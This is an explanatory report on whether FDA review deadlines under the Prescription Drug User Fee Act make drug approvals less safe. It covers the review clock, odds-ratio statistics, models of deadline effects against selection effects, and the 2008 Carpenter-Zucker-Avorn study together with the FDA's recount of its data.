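# Deadline pressure and the safety of regulatory approvals

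## How deadlines for regulatory review work

Once a company submits a product for approval, many regulators have a fixed amount of time to decide. The deadline protects applicants, and the people waiting for the product, from a review that might otherwise take years. But it may also arrive before the reviewers have finished their work, which raises the question of whether fixed deadlines make approvals less safe.

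*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, defines a deadline as a target time for a decision combined with a penalty for the agency that misses it. Deadlines are common in US law, and scholars have long suspected that they lower the quality of decisions. *Deadlines in administrative law*, by Gersen and O'Connell, found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly, and listed lower-quality decisions as a possible side effect. The suspicion is hard to test because few agency decisions have an agreed measure of quality. For example, it is difficult to say whether an environmental rule was a good one, even ten years later.

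Most of the evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold in the United States, because drug approvals are unusually easy to study. The FDA publishes the dates on which it receives each application and approves each drug. Its review deadlines began in 1992, and according to Carpenter and colleagues, it had faced no time constraints on new drug reviews for the previous two decades. When an approved drug turns out to be dangerous, the correction is public, whether it is a label change, an FDA alert or the drug's removal from the market.

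### The 1992 bargain

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, which everyone involved thought was too long. According to Thaul (2013), *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, patient advocates argued that the wait could be the difference between life and death, and the FDA estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer an average of $10 million. The agency wanted money to hire more reviewers. The companies would pay fees for this only if the money added to what Congress already provided and the FDA accepted target times for its reviews. David Kessler, then the FDA's commissioner, negotiated a deal on those terms, and Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992.

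The FDA negotiates the target times with the industry. They go to Congress in a separate document, the goals letter, and are not in the statute itself. Congress has to renew the law every five years, and each renewal comes with a new letter.

The FDA phased in its first goals under *PDUFA Performance Goals, FY 1993*. It committed to act within 12 months on 55% of the applications it received in fiscal year 1994, 70% in 1995 and 80% in 1996. (A US fiscal year starts the previous October.) The full goals, which applied from fiscal 1997, were to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. Priority review is for drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatment.

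The 1997 renewal cut the standard goal to 10 months, again gradually. FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures* raises the share due within 10 months from 30% for fiscal 1999 to 90% for fiscal 2002. This makes it harder to measure how close to its deadline a drug was approved, because a standard application from 1999 had, in effect, two deadlines. The FDA had promised to review 30% of such applications within 10 months and nearly all of them within 12.

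| Fiscal year of application | Priority goal | Standard goal | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 6 months | 12 months | On submission |
| 1999–2001 | 6 months | 12 months, with a rising share due in 10 | On submission |
| 2002–2012 | 6 months | 10 months | On submission |
| 2013–2027, new molecular entities | 6 months (8 from submission) | 10 months (12 from submission) | After a 60-day filing period |

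Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024) report in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* that the median review time for new products fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after 2012. But the law also funded more reviewers. By fiscal 2012, according to Thaul, the fees supplied about half the budget of the FDA's human drugs program and paid for more than 2,000 of its staff. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 therefore mixes the effect of a deadline with that of a much larger agency. Carpenter and colleagues instead compared drugs approved just before the goal date with drugs approved at other times under the same law.

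### The clock, step by step

The last big change to the clock came with the 2012 renewal. Under FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2013 Through 2017*, the clock starts 60 days after the application arrives, once the FDA has checked that the application is complete enough to review, rather than on arrival. The change applies to new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has never before approved, and to new biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms. The current letter, FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, keeps that arrangement.

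If the FDA receives an application for a new drug on January 1, the filing period ends on March 2. The goal date is September 2 for a priority review and January 2 of the following year for a standard one. By day 74 the company receives a letter listing the problems the reviewers have seen so far and giving a planned timetable. Around the middle of the review, an FDA project manager calls with an update, which should cover any major safety concerns. A late-cycle meeting, also added in 2012, comes next, and the FDA intends to finish its primary and secondary reviews before it. If no outside advisory committee will discuss the drug, the meeting generally takes place at least two months before a priority goal date and at least three months before a standard one.

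Reviewers use about the last two months before the deadline to settle remaining issues, such as the wording of the label, conditions for safe use, and faults that inspectors found at a factory. Studies of near-deadline approvals usually look at a period of about that length. Under the post-2012 schedule, approval in those weeks is normal and is not by itself a sign of haste.

The FDA may extend the goal date by three months, once per review cycle, if the company submits a major amendment, such as a new safety study, or if the FDA discovers a factory that the company failed to list. It can't extend the date just because reviewers want more time to think. When an advisory committee meets, reviewers also have less time afterwards than they used to. In the 2012 letter, the FDA aimed to hold these meetings at least three months before a standard goal date and two months before a priority one.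 The current margins are two months for standard reviews and six weeks for priority reviews.

### Acting is not approving

The FDA promises to "review and act on" an application, and it defines acting as sending a complete action letter after a complete review. The letter must either approve the drug or list the deficiencies that prevented approval. A company that fixes them can resubmit, which starts a new review cycle with a goal of two months for small matters such as draft labeling and six months for anything larger.

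A reviewer with serious doubts about an application can meet the deadline by declining it on time. In its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, FDA reported that it had acted on time on 38 of the 40 priority applications for new drugs and biologics from fiscal 2024, and on 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due. But in the first review cycle it had approved only 76% of all the priority applications filed that year and 68% of the standard ones.

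So the deadline puts no formal pressure on anyone to approve a drug, but there is informal pressure. One stated aim of the current review program is to limit the number of review cycles a drug needs before approval, and each refusal adds one. A reviewer who has real but modest doubts three weeks before the deadline is choosing between approving the drug now and creating another round of work for everyone.

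When the FDA misses a goal date, the drug stays under review, but the agency's record suffers. Carpenter and colleagues describe the consequences of failing to meet its goals as embarrassment, pressure from Congress and the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff. The number of applications is small enough for each drug to matter. With 40 priority applications in a year, the FDA can be late on four and still meet a 90% goal, but not on five. Once a drug's goal date has passed, it can no longer count toward that year's goal, so the FDA has less reason to hurry. Approvals therefore cluster just before the goal date.

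The current law expires on September 30, 2027. In August 2026, the FDA published a proposed goals letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032. It set a public meeting for September and a comment deadline of October 16. The proposal keeps the existing review timelines, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary from the biotechnology industry's trade association. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the main change affecting deadlines as a possible one-time extension of three months when an inspection finds problems and the company meets the FDA to discuss its remedies. Outside assessors would also study first-cycle reviews, including missed goal dates. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, cautioned that the draft could still change and that Congress has to pass the renewal.

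### When the time runs out

Deadlines differ in length and, more importantly, in what happens if the regulator has not decided by the date. The FDA's goal date is a performance goal. If the agency misses it, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides, so an unfinished review keeps patients from both the drug's possible harms and its possible benefits.

Courts enforce binding statutory deadlines. When Congress writes into law that an agency shall act by a certain time, people harmed by a delay can sue. Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that a judge may then order the agency to act but may not tell it what to decide. The threat of a lawsuit does not ensure that agencies act on time. Wu (2025) cites reports that the Environmental Protection Agency regularly misses its statutory deadlines by more than two years, and has missed some by more than twenty.

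Congress can enforce such a deadline with a "hammer", a consequence that takes effect automatically if the agency misses it. A 1984 law on hazardous waste banned certain disposal methods if regulations on them weren't issued in time. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the agency's proposed rules would become final if it missed the deadline. Hammers do prompt agencies to act, according to the Congressional Research Service, but one case study found that staff neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior colleagues and arguably had too little time for some of the science. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) argues for using hammers more, as an answer to lawsuits that stall regulation. These examples all concern rulemaking. For product approvals, the equivalent would be automatic approval or rejection when the deadline passes.

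Under some review deadlines, a company may proceed if the regulator does not object in time. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order that blocks the trial. The rule was the same in January 2025. In its commentary on the rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA described a process "that gives reviewers little time to decide".

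An overworked FDA office will therefore delay good drugs if it falls behind on applications to sell them, but let bad trials go ahead if it falls behind on applications to start them. There is still some protection against bad trials, because the FDA can halt a trial after it begins and a trial exposes far fewer people than a drug on general sale. Governments and companies faced the same choice between delay and automatic approval in the short review windows they proposed or used in 2026 for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

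### Measuring safety after approval

Researchers who study whether near-deadline approvals are less safe mostly count postmarket safety events. The most serious is a safety withdrawal, when a drug leaves the market because of the harm it does. A boxed warning, also called a black-box warning, is the most serious warning a US drug label can carry, and it counts as a postmarket event if it is added after the drug goes on sale. Safety alerts are the letters, press releases and advisories that the FDA or the company uses to tell doctors and patients about a danger. Carpenter and colleagues also counted discontinued dosage forms, such as a tablet strength that a company stops selling. These are weaker evidence of a safety problem because companies also drop products that sell badly.

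All of these are actions that regulators and companies took later, so they don't measure how many patients were injured. A new boxed warning may reflect a problem the reviewers should have caught, or a side effect too rare for any trial before approval to have shown. Counting these events is therefore useful only for comparing the two groups of drugs, assuming that unforeseeable problems are about equally common in both.

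Suppose that 20 of 100 drugs approved near the deadline later receive a boxed warning, compared with 10 of 100 approved at other times. The risk is twice as high near the deadline. Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. Here the odds are 20/80, or 0.25, for drugs approved near the deadline and 10/90, or about 0.11, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

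The odds ratio is a little larger than the risk ratio, and the gap widens as events become more common. Even specialists confuse the two. Carpenter and colleagues, for example, found an odds ratio of 3.27 for new boxed warnings but described the probability of a warning as 3.27 times greater. If one in ten of the other drugs received a warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean a risk about 2.7 times as high.

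Some events, such as safety alerts, can happen to the same drug more than once, and some drugs have been on sale longer than others. Researchers compare the rates of these events per year on the market using an incidence rate ratio. Suppose drugs approved near the deadline had 60 safety alerts over a combined 500 years on the market, and the others had 64 over 800 years. The totals are similar, but the rates are 0.12 and 0.08 alerts per year, which gives an incidence rate ratio of 1.5.

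A difference can also arise by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. If the range for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. In the boxed-warning example, the interval runs from 0.99 to 5.1. It barely includes 1, so the doubling of the risk in this sample of 200 drugs could be due to chance.

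Real samples are not much bigger. Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Withdrawals are the hardest outcome to study because they are so rare. If four of 100 near-deadline drugs and one of 100 others were withdrawn, the odds ratio would be 4.1, but its confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to about 38.

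## Why a deadline could make approvals less safe, or only seem to

A larger sample would narrow those intervals but would not explain the difference. If drugs approved near the deadline do turn out to be more dangerous, the deadline may be the cause, because reviewers cut work short or set doubts aside to meet it (a deadline effect). Riskier drugs may also tend to reach a decision around that time, however good the review (a selection effect). A later deadline would reduce a deadline effect but do little about a selection effect.

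### What deadlines are for

Agencies need some time to analyze evidence and weigh competing interests. But the Congressional Research Service points out that excessive delay leaves known dangers in place and makes it hard for companies to plan. Wu quotes a federal appeals court's 1980 warning that delay can also deprive companies, their competitors and the public of economic opportunities.

An agency may not feel those costs, because people are more likely to blame it for a harmful drug than for a good one that arrives a year late. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009) suggest in *The Downside of Deadlines* that a regulator may value time very differently from the citizens it serves, and a deadline is one way to correct for that.

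A deadline is also one of the few tools Congress has. Gersen and O'Connell explain that Congress delegates decisions to agencies because they know more about the subject, so it can rarely dictate what they decide, but it can dictate when. A deadline can force a reluctant agency to act, and it shows staff where to put their effort. Gersen and O'Connell note that deadlines also pull resources away from work that has none. They found that agencies working to a deadline are more likely to issue interim final rules, which skip the usual round of public comment beforehand.

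A firm date also helps outsiders plan. Mastrodimos (2023) argues in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* that companies may invest more when an agency has bound itself to a course of action, but that the agency gives up flexibility. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency committed to a final decision on toxic pollution from vehicles by July 2004 and missed the date. When an environmental group sued, the agency argued that it lacked the information to write the rule, and that acting on incomplete evidence would expose it to claims that its decision was arbitrary. The court still ruled that the date was binding.

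### A late decision shows at once, a bad one years later

According to Carpenter and colleagues, a deadline penalizes only one kind of mistake, which is deciding late. Anyone can see that a decision is late, and a cut in funding for lateness would be certain, measurable and quick. A bad approval may take years to be discovered, if ever, and even then it is hard to show that the reviewers should have known better. An official deciding whether to spend another month checking therefore weighs a definite penalty now against possible embarrassment much later.

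How much a deadline affects the quality of decisions depends on how much time the work needs. In *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) imagine a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes grading a term paper. Professors who used to take 15 minutes will carry on as before, but those who took an hour will have to speed up. Their grading may get worse, or it may not, since some of them may have been wasting half the hour. So evidence that a deadline speeds up decisions doesn't show that it makes them worse.

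The incentive argument also has a gap, because a refusal meets the goal date too. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that refusing a drug before the deadline often just hands the work back to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation, and they cite this as a reason for excluding unapproved drugs from their analysis. A deadline could therefore increase refusals without increasing bad approvals, unless the extra review cycle or complaints from patients also discourage the agency from refusing.

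### A regulator that learns while it waits

Carpenter and Grimmer turned the incentive argument into a mathematical model. A regulator is reviewing a drug without knowing how good it is. Some evidence arrives steadily but is noisy, like monthly measurements of patients' blood pressure. Some comes as sudden bad news, such as a heart attack. The regulator starts with a guess based on drugs in general and revises it as the evidence comes in. After *t* months, its remaining uncertainty about the drug's quality is

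V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where *s* is the uncertainty at the start and σ² is the amount of noise in the evidence. If *s* is 1 and σ² is 6, the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first six months, but only from 0.5 to 0.33 in the next six. Waiting always teaches the regulator something, but less and less.

The regulator can approve the drug at any time or keep waiting. It can't easily reverse an approval, so more information is valuable, but delay does harm. Its best policy is to approve the drug as soon as the evidence reaches a certain threshold. That threshold falls over time because there is less left to learn.

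Now suppose the regulator receives a reward for approving the drug by a fixed date, or a penalty for missing it. Either one lowers the standard of evidence for approval until the date passes, when the standard jumps back to normal. A drug that narrowly missed the lower standard on the last day is then well short of the normal one. Enough good evidence takes time to build up, so the regulator approves nothing for a while after the deadline.

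Carpenter and Grimmer prove that the reward speeds up approvals. They also prove that a larger reward never reduces the chance of approving a drug that should have been refused, and may increase it. This result covers the whole period up to the deadline. It doesn't show that any extra errors fall in the last few weeks, because in their equations the reward lowers the threshold for approval from the start of the review.

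Carpenter and colleagues predict, more specifically, that approvals will cluster just before the deadline and drop off just after it, and that the approvals just before it will include more errors. This is plausible because early in a review the regulator can wait and still be on time, but in the last weeks it has to either decide or miss the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues estimated that, among priority drugs submitted after the six-month goal took effect, a drug still under review was eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold from its peak. Drugs submitted before the 1992 law showed no such peak.

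The drop was messier than the model implies, however. The rate in month seven was still almost two-thirds of that in month six, and there was a second peak in month nine. Standard drugs also had smaller second peaks about three months after their deadlines. The FDA may extend a deadline by three months, so some of these drugs were probably approved just before an extended deadline. Carpenter and colleagues define near-deadline approval by the original deadline, which would put such drugs in the comparison group and make a real deadline effect look smaller.

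A regulator can also become less predictable when its approvals cluster before a deadline and then resume some time after it. Carpenter and Grimmer show that approval times can vary more even as the average falls, and they found that this happened at the FDA between 1988 and 2002. Average approval times fell by more than five months and the number of staff nearly doubled, but approval times for priority drugs varied more. Carpenter and Grimmer think deadlines are the most likely cause, though they can't rule out others.

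In the model, moving the deadline later can lead to more wrongful approvals if the reward stays the same, because the bar stays low for longer. This happens only because the regulator is free to miss the deadline. If the deadline is so short that few drugs can clear the bar in time, the regulator lets most of them run over and reviews them as it normally would. But if the regulator had to decide by the deadline, a shorter one would leave it with less evidence.

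In the simulations, small rewards barely changed the error rate, but the rate rose steeply over a narrow range of larger rewards. A legislature that saw no harm from a mild penalty therefore could not assume that a slightly harsher one would be safe.

The model rewards its regulator only for approving on time, whereas the FDA also gets credit for refusing on time, so the model probably exaggerates the pull toward approval. The model's regulator also only learns how good a drug is, while FDA reviewers can make a drug safer to use, for example by insisting on a clearer label. Carpenter and Grimmer recognize that a product's quality or danger may depend on how long the regulator spends on it, and if so, the model understates the value of a longer review.

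### What a few more months would find

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications, and 100 of them have a serious hidden flaw. In each month of review, the staff find 15% of the remaining flaws.

| Month of review | Flaws found that month | Flaws still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 85.0 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 61.4 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 14.2 |

If the regulator approves every drug in which it finds no flaw, it approves about 20 flawed drugs with a ten-month review and about 38 with a six-month review. The share of approved drugs that are flawed rises from 2.1% to 4.0%.

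Whether ten months is the right length depends on how bad the regulator considers a flawed approval compared with delay. The regulator doesn't know which drugs are sound, so each extra month of review delays all 900 sound ones. Suppose it considers one flawed approval as bad as 300 months of delay, added up across the sound drugs. An extra month of review adds 900 months of delay, so it is worthwhile if the regulator finds at least three flaws. It finds 3.5 in the tenth month and just under three in the eleventh, so it stops after ten.

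The regulator might also face a penalty for going past month six. Four more months of review would add 3,600 months of delay but find 18 flaws, which the regulator considers worth 5,400 months of delay. The net benefit is 1,800 months, or 1.8 months per application. If the regulator dislikes the penalty more than that, it will stop at six months and approve 18 more flawed drugs.

The public might still be better off with the shorter review. If people think a flawed approval is only as bad as 100 months of delay, the four extra months of review find flaws as bad as 1,800 months of delay but add 3,600 months of delay, so they should prefer the shorter review. Carpenter and Grimmer likewise do not claim that deadlines do more harm than good, because the benefit of earlier approvals may outweigh the harm from the errors.

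In this example every drug gets the same amount of time, but at the FDA some get much less than others. Reviewers can finish quickly with an application that raises few questions, so the drugs approved early aren't a random selection. They may not be the most dangerous, even though in the example 61 of the 100 flaws are still hidden after three months.

### Clean files and contested files

A second made-up example shows how this sorting can look like a deadline effect. A regulator approves 1,000 drugs. Of these, 600 have clean files, and 2% of those drugs later have a safety problem. The other 400 have contested files, which reviewers argued over, and 8% of those drugs later have a problem. The regulator approves 400 drugs with clean files early, 200 of each kind near the deadline, and the last 200 with contested files late.

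The problem rate is 2% for drugs approved early, 5% for those approved at the deadline and 8% for those approved late, even though nobody has rushed. The differences come purely from the mix of files in each group.

Late drugs may also become safer during the wait. Suppose the company has to run another study or rewrite the label, and this extra review cycle halves the risk, so that only 4% of late drugs have a problem. Of the 400 deadline drugs, 20 still have one, compared with 16 of the 600 others. The odds are 20/380 and 16/584, an odds ratio of about 1.9. This gap reflects the extra work on the late drugs, since reviewers were no more careless at the deadline.

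The extra work would presumably have helped the 200 contested files approved at the deadline, too. If reviewers would have asked for more work without the deadline, then the deadline is to blame for the files' problems, even though nobody was sloppy. If they thought the evidence was good enough and would have approved those drugs anyway, the deadline made no difference.

Real haste can produce almost the same figure. Suppose the extra cycle does not make late drugs safer, but rushed work raises the risk for contested files approved at the deadline from 8% to 12%.

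| What happens | Early drugs | Deadline drugs | Late drugs | Odds ratio, deadline against all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 2% | 5% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Sorting, and extra work halves the risk of late drugs | 2% | 5% | 4% | 1.9 |
| Sorting, and haste at the deadline | 2% | 7% | 8% | 1.8 |

We therefore can't tell from an odds ratio of 1.8 or 1.9 against all other drugs whether anyone rushed. Comparing deadline drugs only with late ones would be even worse, because the deadline drugs look safer than the late ones if there was haste and can look more dangerous if there wasn't.

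### How to tell the explanations apart

No single comparison settles the matter, but the two explanations differ in what a researcher should find. The table takes each on its own.

| Test | Deadline effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline drugs against early drugs | More problems | More problems |
| Deadline drugs against late drugs | More problems | Fewer problems, unless extra work has made the late drugs safer |
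| The same months of review when no deadline follows them | The excess disappears | The excess remains, if hard files always take that long |
| Adjusting for risks known at the time, such as the disease or the drug's novelty | The excess remains | The excess shrinks |
| Type of problem | Mostly ones that a careful reviewer could have caught | Also ones that nobody could have foreseen |
| More reviewers, same deadline | The excess shrinks | The excess remains |

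Carpenter and colleagues proposed several of these comparisons in 2007. The one in the third row relies on the change in the FDA's own deadlines. For standard drugs, months 11 and 12 came just before the deadline under the 1992 law but after it once the goal became ten months. If drugs approved in those months are inherently risky, they should be about equally risky in both periods. This is a useful test, but a deadline can also change which drugs reviewers finish in which month. If reviewers settle contested files by month 12 instead of month 14 to meet a deadline, approvals of riskier drugs will shift to just before that deadline, whether or not the work was hasty. Other things may also have changed between the two periods, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

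They compared deadline drugs with very early ones to test for a different kind of selection. Perhaps the FDA hurries to approve its most promising drugs by the deadline, and those drugs are more powerful and so have more side effects. If so, drugs approved very early should have at least as many problems, because the agency was presumably even keener to approve them. The comparison can't rule out the sorting in the example above, where the early drugs are the easy ones.

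Carpenter and Grimmer suggest comparing drugs approved immediately before the deadline with those approved immediately after it. The two groups should be otherwise alike if chance determines which side of the deadline a drug falls on, but in their own model the regulator approves every drug that meets the lower standard by the deadline and holds back the rest. The model also has no approvals for a while after the deadline. In a cleaner test, something outside the reviewers' control, such as the calendar or a sudden rise in workload, would determine how much time a file gets.

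## The 2008 study of FDA deadlines and the dispute over its data

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, was the first study of whether review deadlines make drugs less safe. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote it with Jerry Avorn, a professor at Harvard Medical School, and Evan Zucker, then a student there. They sorted drugs by when the FDA had approved them and counted the safety problems that followed. The FDA immediately disputed their figures, and the two sides argued for the next few months over how to classify a few dozen drugs.

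### A crowd of approvals before the goal date

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked whether deadlines had changed when the FDA approves drugs, and whether drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe. To study timing, they used every new molecular entity approved from 1950 to 2005, including about four decades of approvals without deadlines. To study safety, they used the 313 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004 and later approved. The FDA approved 97 of these in the last two months before the deadline and the other 216 earlier or later.

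The researchers expected approvals to cluster before the goal date because, as Carpenter and colleagues noted in their 2007 methods paper, the law neither required two-month reviews nor ruled out an occasional two-year one. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* reports that a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after it. Approvals did not cluster this way in the decades before 1992.

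### The safety counts

Companies had withdrawn 7 of the 97 near-deadline drugs for safety reasons, compared with 4 of the 216 others. The odds of withdrawal were 7/90, or 0.078, for the near-deadline drugs and 4/212, or 0.019, for the others, which gives an odds ratio of 4.1. Ten of the near-deadline drugs and 4 of the others received new boxed warnings, which gives an odds ratio of 6.1.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn then adjusted for other characteristics of the drugs, using a form of regression designed for small numbers of events. The adjustment raised the odds ratio for withdrawals to 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and lowered the ratio for boxed warnings to 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5). Companies were also more likely to discontinue a dosage form of a near-deadline drug, with an odds ratio of 3.3, but discontinuation is the weakest of the three signs of a safety problem.

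Neither of the main intervals includes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gaps, if the counts are right. But the intervals are so wide that they show almost nothing about the size of the gaps. They include ratios as low as 1.3, which would be a minor concern, and as high as 27.8, which would be a very serious one. The analysis of withdrawals rests on 11 drugs and that of boxed warnings on 14. Some drugs had both problems, so only 21 had either. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 of those 21 were near-deadline approvals.

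CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists several famous cases: the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all of which had left the market by 2005. Carpenter did not claim that the deadline had caused any of these cases. He said "you can't point to any single case" and conclude that two more months would have made the difference.

### Comparisons with early and late approvals

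The researchers compared the near-deadline drugs with the early approvals and, separately, with the late approvals among the 216 other drugs. The near-deadline drugs had more problems than the very early ones, as both a deadline effect and a selection effect would predict. They also had more problems than the drugs approved after the deadline, which counts against selection alone but not against selection combined with extra work on the late drugs. In Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals*, Carpenter said that drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons and two to seven times as likely to receive a new boxed warning.

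The researchers also looked for signs that the drugs approved near the deadline were riskier to begin with. Harvard Magazine reports that these drugs were no more likely than others to have gone before an advisory committee or to be the first of their class. They were also no more likely to treat diseases that put many people in hospital, which the researchers used as a measure of demand. These findings make some kinds of selection less plausible. Of these measures, a committee hearing is perhaps the best indicator that an application was contested, but a rough one, because reviewers can have serious doubts about a drug that never reaches a committee.

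Finally, they tested whether the length of the review predicted later problems, and it didn't. This also counts against simple sorting, because if contested files took longer and stayed riskier, problems should have been more common after longer reviews. But it casts some doubt on the idea that time by itself makes a review better, because then longer reviews should have led to fewer problems. The two tendencies could have cancelled out. The timing of the approval relative to the deadline did predict problems. For example, six months is right at the deadline for a priority drug but early for a standard one.

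Taken at face value, the results fit a deadline effect and sorting with extra work about equally well, and they fit simple sorting less well. The FDA objected to taking the results at face value.

### The FDA counts again

On the day the study came out, Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug center, told a conference that the agency had tried and failed to confirm the numbers. According to IN VIVO Blog's *FDA's "Roadside Bombs" and "Insurgents"* (2008), he called the differences considerable and said the question had a "right answer".

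Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug center, rejected the idea. KFF Health News quotes her as saying that the deadlines were "guidelines" and that the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesman added that the head of new drug reviews had authorized managers earlier that year to miss a deadline if necessary. Woodcock also pointed out, in CTV News, that the FDA could refuse any drug whose safety was in question. Carpenter responded in Harvard Magazine that missing a date mainly hurts the agency's reputation. As a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to voice their opinions.

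The more useful part of the FDA's response was its published count of the new molecular entities it had received from 1993 to 2004 and approved by the end of 2005, with their withdrawals and new boxed warnings up to December 2007. The FDA listed by name and date the drugs that had problems. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and his colleagues Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple set out the agency's case in a letter to the journal that July.

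Their data covered 314 drugs, 88 of them approved near the deadline. They counted 11 withdrawals, as the original study had, but classed five of the withdrawn drugs as near-deadline approvals instead of seven. They also found 29 new boxed warnings, compared with 14 in the original study. Drugs approved near the deadline still had higher rates of withdrawal (5.7% against 2.7%) and new boxed warnings (11.4% against 8.4%), but neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.19 and P = 0.395, respectively). A P-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no difference between the groups, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

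The table compares the counts. Its odds ratios come directly from the numbers of drugs, without adjustment.

| Count | Near the deadline | All others | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, withdrawals | 7 of 97 | 4 of 216 | 4.1 (1.2 to 14) |
| Original study, boxed warnings | 10 of 97 | 4 of 216 | 6.1 (1.9 to 20) |
| Original study, either problem | 14 of 97 | 7 of 216 | 5.0 (2.0 to 13) |
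| FDA, withdrawals | 5 of 88 | 6 of 226 | 2.2 (0.7 to 7.4) |
| FDA, boxed warnings | 10 of 88 | 19 of 226 | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| FDA, either problem | 13 of 88 | 23 of 226 | 1.5 (0.7 to 3.2) |

The two sides disagree about withdrawals mostly because they put two drugs in different groups. Their disagreement about boxed warnings is almost entirely over the comparison group, where the FDA counted 19 warnings and the original study only four. Both counted ten among drugs approved near the deadline.

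### Why the boxed warnings differ

Part of the reason is that the FDA kept counting longer. On its own list, the odds ratio falls as the stopping date gets later. By the end of 2004, six near-deadline drugs and six others had received new boxed warnings, an odds ratio of 2.7. By the end of 2005, the numbers were seven and twelve, and the ratio was 1.5. By the end of 2007, they were ten and nineteen, and the ratio was 1.4.

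Many of the later boxed warnings are poor evidence of the quality of any one review, since the drugs would have received them even if the reviewers had done their work perfectly. Seven of the 13 warnings that the comparison group gained after 2004 went to antidepressants and antipsychotics, because the FDA had decided to put warnings on those whole classes of drugs. The same thing happened to drugs approved near the deadline. The diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos received their warnings on the same day in August 2007.

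The stopping date doesn't explain the whole discrepancy, though. Even counting only through the end of 2004, the FDA's list has six warnings in the comparison group, two more than the original study found in total. Carpenter later conceded that his team had missed some warnings.

### What counts as near the deadline

The FDA's definition of a near-deadline approval also has problems. It covers only drugs approved in their first review cycle. The approval must come in months 5 and 6 for priority drugs, and for standard drugs in months 11 and 12 under the 1992 law or months 9 and 10 after the 1997 renewal. According to a note to the data, these periods don't necessarily match the goals for individual applications.

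The FDA often took longer than ten months to review standard applications, because the ten-month goal was phased in gradually. Carpenter and colleagues noted in 2007 that, by June 2000, the FDA had met the goal for 51% of the standard applications from fiscal 1999. The application for the eczema cream Elidel, for example, reached the FDA on December 15, 2000 and was approved on December 13, 2001, two days short of 12 months. Elidel later received a boxed warning, and the FDA counted it as an approval away from the deadline.

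Drugs that went through several review cycles raise a larger problem. Throckmorton told the same conference that almost every approval comes at or just before a goal date, so the exceptions might not be representative. Yet by the FDA's count, only 88 of 314 approvals were near the deadline. The difference is probably partly because the FDA's definition ignores the new goal date that a resubmitted drug gets. The FDA may therefore have approved some drugs in the comparison group days before a deadline in their second or third cycle.

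On the FDA's list, 19 of the 23 comparison drugs with a safety problem had needed more than one review cycle, so the comparison group isn't free of deadlines. This doesn't show that extra cycles are dangerous, since many drugs without problems also went through them. But the comparison understates the harm from deadlines if they also do harm in later cycles, and overstates the harm from haste if the extra cycles made those drugs safer.

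### Drugs for grave illnesses

Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple also offered an explanation for whatever difference remained. Priority drugs often treat serious illnesses, for which patients and doctors will accept more risk, so such a drug may later need a boxed warning even if the reviewers made no mistake. If the FDA tends to approve these drugs close to the deadline, the difference is a selection effect.

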